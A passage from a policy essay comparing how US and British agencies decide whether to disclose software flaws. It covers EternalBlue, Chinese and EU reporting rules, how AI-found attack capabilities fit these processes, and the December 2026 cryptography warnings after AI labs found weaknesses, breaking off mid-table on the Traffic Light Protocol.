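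An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't public submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat, with a list of the affected products and a recommendation on whether to disclose it. The NSA has one business day to tell the other agencies, which have five business days to respond. If they disagree, they have seven more to settle it. If they still disagree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, looks for consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. A disputed case could easily take a month.

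If the board decides to disclose a vulnerability, the government tells the product's maker within seven business days where possible, and coordinated disclosure begins. If the board decides to keep the vulnerability secret, it reconsiders that decision every year until the vulnerability becomes public or no longer matters.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The Defense Department's representation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, while the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each have a seat. The civilian members include Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and State. The health department has no permanent seat, but it could ask to take part in a case about hospital software.

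The board weighs four groups of considerations:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether a patch would reach the people who need it.
- **Intelligence and law enforcement:** how useful the flaw is, whether the government has another way to get the same access, and whether disclosure would expose its sources or methods.
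- **Commerce:** what would happen to the government's relations with industry if companies learned that it had known about the flaw.
- **International relations:** the same question about allies and other countries.

As one of the defensive considerations, the board has to judge whether enough users would install a patch to offset the harm of teaching attackers about the flaw. In the earlier harm formula, this means comparing the repair rate with the rate at which attackers learn.

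The board can also choose a course between full disclosure and silence. It can tell some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, restrict how the government uses the flaw, secretly warn allied governments, or inform the maker indirectly.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter excludes badly configured equipment, the misuse of a product's ordinary features, and products designed without security. It also sensibly excludes flaws that researchers or incident teams already intend to disclose quickly, since a review would only delay disclosure. The exemption for agreements with foreign partners and private companies is more troubling. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

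#### What the numbers show

The U.S. government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal 2023, according to ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the first official count to become public (Zetter, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). Ten of them were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the government had apparently held those back at first. This is some evidence that repeat reviews change decisions.

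The number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review go to Congress in a classified report, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were most of what the government knew about or a small part of it. The intelligence agencies also don't track how many of the disclosed flaws the makers patched. The board has to predict whether a patch will appear, so it would be useful to know how often its predictions were right.

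#### Pressure to change the process

The charter is an executive policy that a president can rewrite. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes Andi Wilson of the think tank New America, who said a later administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has put some reporting duties into law, and the statute, reproduced on govinfo, requires yearly figures.

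As of September 2026, the equities process had not adapted to AI, according to Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who both know the process well. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, argued that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use because AI will find so many more of them. Mozilla's experience supports their argument. It found 271 Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview, about seven times as many as the whole equities process disclosed in a year and too many for a monthly meeting to debate one at a time.

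The administration's main addition so far is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws launched in July 2026 under an executive order. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) says that Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes them to vendors through the platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. It handles flaws that companies choose to share, so it doesn't settle what the NSA should do with the flaws it holds. A month after the launch, experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they had serious doubts about Gold Eagle because it was small and voluntary.

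### The British process

GCHQ (2018) published its own rules a year after the Americans and said that it doesn't disclose every flaw it finds. A technical panel from across the intelligence agencies considers each flaw, a more senior Equity Board takes the harder cases, and the head of the NCSC chairs a committee that oversees the process. An exceptional case can go to the director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary. Officials consider whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much intelligence work depends on it, and how much harm it could do to Britain and its allies. They review each flaw they keep at least once a year.

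The British test for secrecy is similar to the American one. *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), refers to a "clear and overriding" national security case for keeping a flaw secret. IPCO inspects how British agencies use their surveillance powers, and its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* records that it also oversees this process to reassure the public. The American charter created no comparable outside inspector.

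The American arrangement looks better on membership. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, says in its statement *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the people who decide in Britain seem to come almost entirely from the intelligence community. The Equity Board can include other departments, but GCHQ didn't name them. The head of the NCSC is in charge, which gives defence a strong voice, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

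Britain also allows a second reason for withholding a flaw. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said GCHQ may withhold one because disclosure "could reduce the security of people who use the product". This information-hazard argument can apply even when GCHQ does not want to use the flaw, and it is most plausible when nobody can write a patch.

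### A flaw the NSA kept and one it reported

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, that former officials described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary, and that some had worried about what would happen if others obtained it. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, and on 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

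WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports an estimated cost to the health service of £92 million. NotPetya, which used the same exploit, followed in June and did far more damage worldwide. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) treats the two attacks as the clearest illustration of what is at stake when the US government uses vulnerabilities.

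Defenders of the NSA can argue that the disaster was mostly a failure to install a patch that had been available for 59 days. The English health service's technology body had sent alerts about the patch in March and April, but many organisations still hadn't installed it.

But slow patching also makes the long secrecy more harmful. If organisations patched steadily at the pace Edwards measured for flaws that CISA lists as exploited, about 79% would still be exposed 59 days after the patch. With five years' notice, only about 13% would still be exposed, even at the slower pace for unlisted flaws. Windows often updates itself, so the real percentages in 2017 were probably lower, but the difference between two months and five years would still have been large.

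The NSA would have had little warning from studies of rediscovery that it might lose EternalBlue, because the exploit was stolen. Theft is also worse than rediscovery, because the thief gets a finished tool. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should therefore consider the chance of losing control of the exploit. That chance depends on the agency's own security, which is hard for the agency to judge impartially.

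In January 2020 the NSA chose to disclose a flaw it had found in how Windows 10 checked the digital certificates that show where software and websites come from. An attacker could have used the flaw to pass off malicious software as a trusted company's. The NSA told Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 January. The NSA published its own advisory the same day and, for the first time, let Microsoft credit it by name. Anne Neuberger, who led the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, presented the decision as a way to build trust. CISA gave federal agencies ten business days to install the patch.

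The flaw made headlines because the NSA's name was attached to it, although Microsoft had rated it only "important". Within about two days, researchers had published working demonstrations of it. Microsoft had seen no attacks before the patch. Because the patch was ready before the announcement, the publicity encouraged users to install it. In the hospital case, the same publicity before a fix was ready would help attackers just as much but defenders less.

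In May 2019 Microsoft credited Britain's NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let an attack spread from machine to machine as WannaCry did. Both cases show that agencies sometimes disclose valuable flaws. But they are weak evidence of what agencies usually do, because an agency can publicise the flaws it reports and say nothing about the ones it keeps.

### When a government is the one receiving reports

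The equities processes cover flaws that governments find. Some governments also require companies to report flaws to them, which creates another risk because a collection of unpatched flaws is useful to attackers. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unpatched flaws in 2013.

#### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that make or supply network products in China have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also restricts what researchers may publish before a patch exists and bars them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software, and told the volunteers who maintained it, in line with the standards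 of coordinated disclosure. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't reported the flaw to the government promptly.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the ministry shares them with China's national response team, whose partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more secret flaws, probably because of the new rule.

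This evidence shows that Chinese intelligence can access the reports. It is less conclusive about whether hackers have used them, because Chinese teams were already good at finding flaws and Microsoft inferred a cause from the timing. A company that reports under the rule still has to assume that an attacker may know about a flaw two days after the company does, long before most patches are ready.

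#### The European Union's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform.

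In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, more than 50 security experts objected in an open letter. They feared that dozens of government bodies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which hackers might steal and intelligence services might use. They also thought the reporting duty could discourage researchers from telling makers about flaws. They asked legislators to ban the use of the reports for intelligence or surveillance, and to count the reporting deadline only from when a patch was available.

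The final law kept the 24-hour reporting deadline but added safeguards. The national team that first receives a report can delay passing it to other countries on security grounds. In exceptional cases, a maker can ask that ENISA receive only limited information at first. The duty also covers far fewer flaws than China's, since it applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Keeping such a flaw secret protects less because at least one attacker already knows about it, though others could still learn of it from a leak.

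The European reporting duty had been in force for less than three months by early December 2026, too short a time to judge its safeguards. Companies would quickly notice if reporting was slow or burdensome, but covert use of a report could stay hidden for years, as the NSA's use of EternalBlue did. Useful early figures would include how often national teams delay sharing reports and how many people can open a report on an unpatched vulnerability.

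The same worry now applies to American AI companies. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA wants a "first look" at their cryptography findings.

### The charge that the processes favour secrecy

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, writes that the American process was meant to weigh secrecy against safety, but that "the scales are tilted" toward secrecy. The design of the process gives his criticism some support. The NSA runs the secretariat that handles every case, and the government itself signs the agreements that exempt flaws from review. In Britain, nearly all the people who make the decision work in intelligence. Officials who keep a flaw secret can also see the benefit directly in the intelligence it brings in, whereas the harm falls on strangers and may never come to light.

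Agencies say they disclose most of the flaws they find. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its review and affected products made or used in the United States. Levy said that GCHQ disclosed flaws by default and needed "a very good reason" not to. In 2016 Healey estimated that the American stockpile held dozens of flaws, far fewer than many people assumed.

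Fortune (2016) reported that Dave Aitel, who had worked at the NSA, and Matt Tait, who had worked at GCHQ, argued instead that the American process puts the country at a disadvantage. They said that rival governments face less scrutiny and that spies will depend more on vulnerabilities as strong encryption spreads.

A high disclosure rate doesn't refute Soghoian's charge. If an agency reports nine minor flaws and keeps one like EternalBlue, it has disclosed 90% of its flaws, but the one it kept may be more dangerous than the other nine combined. The rate also doesn't measure timing. An agency could use a flaw for years, disclose it once it was no longer needed, and count it as a disclosure. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, noted how little data there was on the American process, and the one-page count for 2023 has improved this only slightly. It would help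 a great deal to know how many flaws the government is keeping and how long it had known about each flaw it disclosed, and neither figure would identify a product.

AI changes the incentives for both sides of this dispute. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says faster discovery could leave governments with fewer flaws to use. Agencies might then be more reluctant to disclose the flaws they still have, although each would also be worth less because others could rediscover it sooner. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, who sees a growing tension between offence and defence and wants governments to concentrate on rapid repair. Faster rediscovery makes her conclusion more persuasive for ordinary flaws than for the rare flaw that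 only one agency is likely to find.

### An AI capability under the same rules

If an agency discovered that a model could break into hospital records systems, it would have trouble getting the American board to consider that capability. The board's charter covers vulnerabilities in information systems, not models that are good at finding them. Using the model for attacks might also count as misuse of a product's ordinary features, which the charter excludes. The agency could submit each flaw the model found, but the board could rule on all of them without anyone deciding whether to warn hospitals about the model. That decision would have no fixed deadline, no vote by other departments and no yearly review.

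Many of the board's considerations would still make sense, however.

| Consideration | A flaw in the records system | A model that can find such flaws |
|---|---|---|
| How many people does it put at risk? | Several hundred hospitals and their patients | Users of almost any software |
| How soon will attackers learn of it? | Uncertain, possibly years | Probably within months, as open-weight models catch up |
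| Will someone issue a patch? | Probably the records company | No patch removes the capability |
| Will users protect themselves? | Many will install the patch late | Some will reduce their exposure, if they believe the warning |
| How useful is it to intelligence? | It gives access to users of one product | It gives access to many targets, until rivals have it too |
| Would disclosure expose sources? | Possibly | Possibly, unless the developer has already published |
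| Would secrecy damage relationships? | Mainly with the records company | With AI developers, software makers and allies |

The considerations about harm, discovery, intelligence value, sources and relationships apply to AI-enabled attack capability with little change. The two about patches and their installation do not apply, although they provide much of the reason for disclosing an ordinary flaw. The agency would instead have to estimate what hospitals could do without a patch, such as taking systems off the internet or rehearsing for an outage.

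Coordinated disclosure is also harder to apply to an AI capability, because neither the records company nor the model's developer controls the next developer's model. A deadline normally puts pressure on a company that can avoid embarrassment by finishing a patch. Since no company can patch a capability out of every model, the agency would have to choose a publication date for other reasons, such as when an open-weight model is likely to catch up.

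Reviews would also need to be more frequent. Yearly reviews suit secret flaws, which may survive for several years and stop mattering once most users have installed the patch. A capability has no such end point, and it continues to threaten hospitals after everyone knows about it. Keeping it secret becomes less useful as other models catch up. At the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured, an open-weight model could match a new closed one before the first yearly review, so a review every month or two would be more realistic.

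GCHQ's second reason for silence would be the hardest to adapt to AI capabilities. Withholding an unfixable flaw in one product makes sense if publicity would only help attackers. But no capability is ever completely fixed, so officials could use the same reasoning to justify silence every time, even when hospitals could take useful precautions. The American board's intermediate options fit better, especially telling organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. For a capability, that would mean a warning with practical advice but no product name or method.

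## A warning without details: the cryptography notices of December 2026

In December 2026, American and British agencies issued a warning about cryptography much like this one. Their notices were partial warnings, which publicly disclose that a threat exists but withhold its target, its method or both. In this case, the agencies withheld both.

Cryptography keeps data secret and lets a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. Much of the internet relies on two older families of methods for this. RSA, from the 1970s, depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography is newer and uses shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer would break both, so in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography. These encryption and signature methods run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks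 by quantum ones.

### The notices, in order

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the episode began with a week of speculation that AI was about to crack encryption. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new cryptographic standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

On 2 December the NSA told the operators and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

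The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement. They had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

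On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

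NIST (2026) posted its own statement late that afternoon. According to Soghoian's summary, NIST remained confident in its post-quantum standards, promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, and named no algorithms either.

On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a few more details in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said they had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

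### Why cryptography is a hard case

Replacing an encryption method takes years, far longer than installing an ordinary software patch. An executive order of June 2026 sets American deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, according to Matishak and Martin. The NCSC wants the highest-priority British systems finished by the end of 2030. These dates may be optimistic. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, recalls that the White House once gave federal agencies until December 2009 to start signing their internet address records, to stop impostors from altering them. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST still finds federal domains without signatures.

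A half-finished replacement may also give very little protection. Computers decide which websites and updates to trust by checking signatures against a short list of master certificates. If a hospital adds a new post-quantum certificate to all its computers but leaves the old one on the list, an attacker who can forge the old signature can still fool all of them. The hospital is safe from forgery only once its computers stop trusting the old certificate, and some of its equipment may be too old to update.

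Secrecy raises a different problem, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. A test usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows who should worry. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. Some data will be exposed too early if

x + y > z

A hospital that must protect patient records for 50 years and needs five years to change its systems is at risk from any attack that arrives within 55 years. For a password that is used once and discarded, the time it must stay secret, *x*, is almost zero. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin applies similar reasoning to the notices. The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while Bellovin doesn't much mind who can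 read about his Amazon purchases by then.

A warning can reduce only *y*. If it cuts the hospital's replacement time from nine years to four, an attacker collects five fewer years of readable records but keeps everything recorded before the change. Repairing a system doesn't end the danger to data already recorded, although the harm formula used earlier assumed it would, so nobody can later undo the damage caused by delaying a warning.

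The case for silence is also stronger than usual. Attackers would have years to use anything they learned, and they could start recording encrypted data at once without knowing what the weakness was. But the NSA says that adversaries already collect such data, and the prospect of quantum computers gave them a reason to do so long before December. The notices probably had more effect on rival researchers, who learned from them that a search for mathematical weaknesses would succeed. The Smyth Report created the same kind of idea hazard for atomic weapons.

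Cryptography suits a partial warning well in one respect. The remedy is the same whichever older algorithm is weak, because the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics. A hospital can start replacing its encryption without knowing what the AI models found. It needs more detail only to decide which systems to replace first and what to use in the meantime where no post-quantum option is ready.

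### What outsiders inferred

The NSA gave some of that detail in its technical guidance, and readers quickly started looking for clues in it. The guidance told operators to look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved lists. Its examples included every elliptic curve except two larger ones, so they covered the 256-bit curves that secure much of the web. They did not include RSA, and the NSA accepted RSA with long keys, or one of the larger curves, as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, concluded the same day that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026).

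Valsorda also thought the attack probably ran on ordinary computers. He reasoned that a better method for quantum computers would not be a significant threat yet unless somebody had also made great progress in building the machines, and the NSA mentioned no such progress. The NSA also now accepted a widely available hybrid method, which combines an old algorithm with a new one. It had previously advised against hybrids, so Valsorda took the change as a sign of hurry.

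Hurst respected Valsorda's judgement but was less convinced. The NSA's 2025 guidance had already specified the same larger curve and the same RSA key length, so he would have expected them in the new document "with or without a new attack". Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin also note that the guidance never describes the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

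These objections greatly reduce the list's value as evidence. If the NSA would almost certainly have published it anyway, readers can infer little from it about which algorithm is weak. The decision to allow hybrids is better evidence because it broke with past advice, but it suggests urgency without indicating which algorithm is at risk.

Other experts still leaned towards Valsorda's reading. Bellovin thought that some AI system had probably found a method good enough to threaten the smaller curves but had made no progress on factoring, since the NSA still accepts RSA. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, would have expected AI to threaten the post-quantum algorithms more than the old ones, because they are new and less studied. But the list of algorithms to look for suggested to him that somebody had found a weakness in elliptic curves.

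Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, was more cautious in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. He offered three possible explanations: a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way of correcting quantum computers' errors. He saw no public information that made any of them more likely. Two days later, the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. This counted against the third explanation, an advance in quantum computing, but did not rule out the other two.

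The table separates what the agencies and companies had confirmed by 7 December from what other people had inferred or heard.

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | US agencies, the NCSC, Anthropic and OpenAI | Confirmed |
| The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Anthropic and OpenAI | Confirmed by the finders |
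| The weakness affects 256-bit elliptic curves | Valsorda, from the guidance; Schneier, from an unnamed source | Unconfirmed; Hurst doubts that the guidance shows it |
| The attack needs no quantum computer | Valsorda, by inference | Unconfirmed; Whitehouse would not say |
| The weakness affects RSA | Cloudflare's chief executive, in early advice | Unconfirmed; the NSA accepts long RSA keys as a stopgap |

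### Hints from people with inside knowledge

The last claim came from Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his post on X, where he said that Cloudflare had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", though he could not give all the details yet. His guidance on which systems to worry about was "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he soon retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

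Prince may only have meant that organisations should replace both families eventually, which was already official policy. But a hospital that took him literally would have rejected RSA, which the NSA was recommending as a stopgap. Nobody without a briefing could tell whether he had revealed something the NSA was hiding or had been careless.

In an update to his post, Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, one of the curves Valsorda suspected, but he did not know the details. He added that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a working system.

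The hint may be independent support for Valsorda, but his analysis was already circulating widely, and Schneier had quoted it in the same post. The hint is strong evidence if Schneier's source knew of the finding directly, and adds nothing if the source had heard the theory from other cryptographers. Readers had no way to check. By 5 December, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) described rumours that had gone from vague to specific within days.

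The agencies could have expected some of this. In 2015 the NSA advised organisations that had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend money on the move, and to prepare for post-quantum algorithms instead. It gave few reasons, and the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes wrote a paper, *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, assessing theories about its motives. One theory was that the NSA had learned to break elliptic curves. Experts study NSA advice closely because they assume the agency knows more than it publishes.

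### What the secrecy achieved

The agencies kept the method secret. A week after the first notice, nobody had published an attack, and no official had named an algorithm.

Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, the attackers who matter are foreign governments, which employ people who can read NSA guidance as closely as Valsorda did. Withholding the method could still delay them by months or years of research. Withholding the algorithm's name probably delays them much less, although official confirmation would spare them from investigating the wrong one.

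Other laboratories' models may find the weakness anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third laboratory with a comparable model could do the same. The companies have not disclosed whether they found the same weakness, which makes this evidence weaker. They warn in their statement that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". OpenAI has reportedly told its researchers to stop working on cryptography, but Schneier expects this to help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

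It is too early to measure how much the notices hurried defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, but they knew the full details of the weaknesses, so their response is little guide to how a hospital would respond to the public version. Their haste may be evidence of the danger, since they plan to finish more than three years before the NCSC's deadline for high-priority systems. But they are also young companies with strong technical staff and a reputation to protect, so they might have hurried even if the risk was fairly remote.

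A survey of the certificates and equipment that hospitals, banks and factories still use would measure slower organisations' progress better than the simpler check of tracking how much internet traffic uses post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse put the British figure for traffic at about 70% before the notices could have had any effect. Most of that came from a few large companies updating browsers and servers, which required nothing of their users.

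### What it cost

Some readers misunderstood the release. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond the NSA's words and added that the agency "Tells Everyone to Drop Compromised Systems". Garrett found people interpreting the same release as "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" or "It depends".

The wording contributed to this, because denying an "immediate and widespread threat" does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. Valsorda noticed this and suggested that the attack might be so expensive that only a few organisations could afford it. Whitehouse said more plainly the next day that there was "no immediate threat", but by then the two American notices had both been circulating overnight. The urgent one was meant for people who protect state secrets and the calm one for everybody else, but anyone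 could read both.

People were also confused about which discovery the agencies meant. Two days earlier Anthropic had published research that slightly reduced confidence in the new algorithms, and now the NSA wanted people to adopt those algorithms faster. Whitehouse explained on Thursday that the two findings were separate, and the companies did so in writing on Saturday. The American agencies could have explained this in one sentence on Wednesday, with almost no benefit to attackers.

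The financial effects are harder to attribute to the lack of detail. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, was at a two-year low on 3 December. Caputo and colleagues describe investors selling cryptocurrencies and buying shares in cybersecurity companies as they tried to interpret the warnings. But disclosing more might not have prevented the fall. If Valsorda is right, naming the curve could have pushed the price lower, and the loss would reflect a real weakness. If he is wrong, investors lost money on a guess that officials could have corrected. In either case, anyone who had been briefed could trade with people who knew less.

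Soghoian worries most about a rushed replacement. Organisations spent years planning and testing before they changed their software for the year 2000. He fears they will now make a similar upgrade without that preparation, and cites the US aviation regulator's recent outage as a warning.

By Saturday officials were trying to reduce the alarm. "Bank accounts are not being drained," one told Caputo and colleagues, adding that people did not need to hoard food.

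### Calm, or more information

Whitehouse and Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, think people should read less into the notices. According to Soghoian, Joyce calls the move to post-quantum cryptography a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Whitehouse left the British deadlines unchanged but said that, after the discovery, nobody should treat them as optional. Some organisations had apparently been waiting because a quantum computer able to break encryption "may never turn up". He said ordinary people will mostly get the new protection through automatic updates.

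This is sensible advice for most readers, and it fits everything the agencies and companies have confirmed. Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that operators of national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January, which gave the NSA an ordinary reason to press them in December. But readers have to take the reassurance on trust, because Whitehouse knows classified facts he cannot share and the public record doesn't show whether Joyce has seen them.

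Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. He writes that the people who know are now sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. NIST sets the civilian standards but has published very little. The NSA has been the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. Soghoian also wants to know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses, the kind of secret the equities process is supposed to review.

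Independent experts could check that the recommended stopgaps are sound, estimate roughly what resources the attack requires, and tell journalists when a headline is wrong, all without publishing the method. Officials can't do these things credibly. But a larger group is more likely to leak, and in December hints spread within two days from a group that was presumably small. Cryptographers who were free to talk would also find it hard to avoid naming the algorithm, because so many useful questions depend on which algorithm is affected.

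So the disagreement is largely about the value of keeping that name secret. The case for secrecy was reasonable on 2 December, but it weakened with each day of speculation, because foreign governments already had a leading theory to investigate while hospitals and banks could not use the same theory to justify a large expense. The earlier comparison of the blogger and the agency suggests that confirmation would now help defenders more than it would help foreign governments. That judgement could reverse if Valsorda's theory is wrong, because those governments may be wasting effort on the wrong algorithm and an official correction would redirect them.

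### When a quiet fix worked

Fifty years earlier, the NSA gave no warning about a cryptographic discovery. In the early 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher for unclassified data, and IBM proposed the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. By 1974 IBM's researchers had discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA also knew about. IBM chose the cipher's internal tables so that DES would resist the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept its reasons secret.

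Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained this in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Publishing the design criteria would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost some of its advantage over other countries. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had already published the same technique around 1990, ending about sixteen years of secrecy. They found that DES resisted it unusually well.

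Everyone who used DES got the protection without having to know about the attack or do anything. IBM's design team made the change before anyone had installed the cipher, so every copy included it and no old copies had to be replaced.

The secrecy still led some outsiders to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables, because they could see that somebody had chosen the tables with care but could not learn why. They had better grounds for complaint about the key, which was only 56 bits long. The NSA had helped to protect DES against a secret attack, but it had also supported this key length. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the agency had convinced IBM that the shorter key was sufficient. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could find a DES key in a few days simply by trying possible keys.

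Designers elsewhere did not have this protection. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, thirteen years after IBM's discovery, and differential cryptanalysis was very effective against it. Coppersmith's account suggests that the NSA would have considered such weaknesses in foreign ciphers a benefit.

The agencies could not have repeated this in 2026, mainly because the weak algorithms are already widely used. Browser makers, banks, hospitals and equipment suppliers in many countries have to work to replace them, and all of them need a reason to do it. Much of the work also happens in open standards groups and open-source projects, where other engineers would question an unexplained rush. And the tables chosen for DES protected its users' messages from the first day, whereas no change made now can protect data that somebody has already recorded.

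The secret is also harder to keep than it was in 1974, when a few specialists at IBM and the NSA knew of the discovery and rivals had to find it by human effort. In 2026 two competing companies used AI models to find weaknesses within months, and other developers are building models of similar ability.

Unlike the designers of DES, the government had a true and public reason to replace the old algorithms, because quantum computers threatened them. It could have pressed for faster migration without mentioning AI, and a few large companies could then have updated much of the web quietly, as they had already begun to do. But the quantum threat had been public for about thirty years, and Whitehouse's remarks suggest that some organisations were still treating the deadlines as optional. A quiet approach would have missed those organisations.

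## Ways to limit a disclosure and still be believed

A warning is harder to believe and act on when its issuer withholds the evidence. In the hospital case, a finance director who has to pay for a week without the records system will ask how the agency knows there is a danger. An agency can rely partly on its reputation, which is harder for a company with a product to sell. Governments, companies and researchers have tried several ways to make a claim credible without publishing its dangerous details.

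### Telling fewer people

The oldest method is to show the evidence only to people who can use it. Security teams often mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels for how widely recipients may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. According to FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, its purpose is to increase sharing of potentially sensitive information.

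| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
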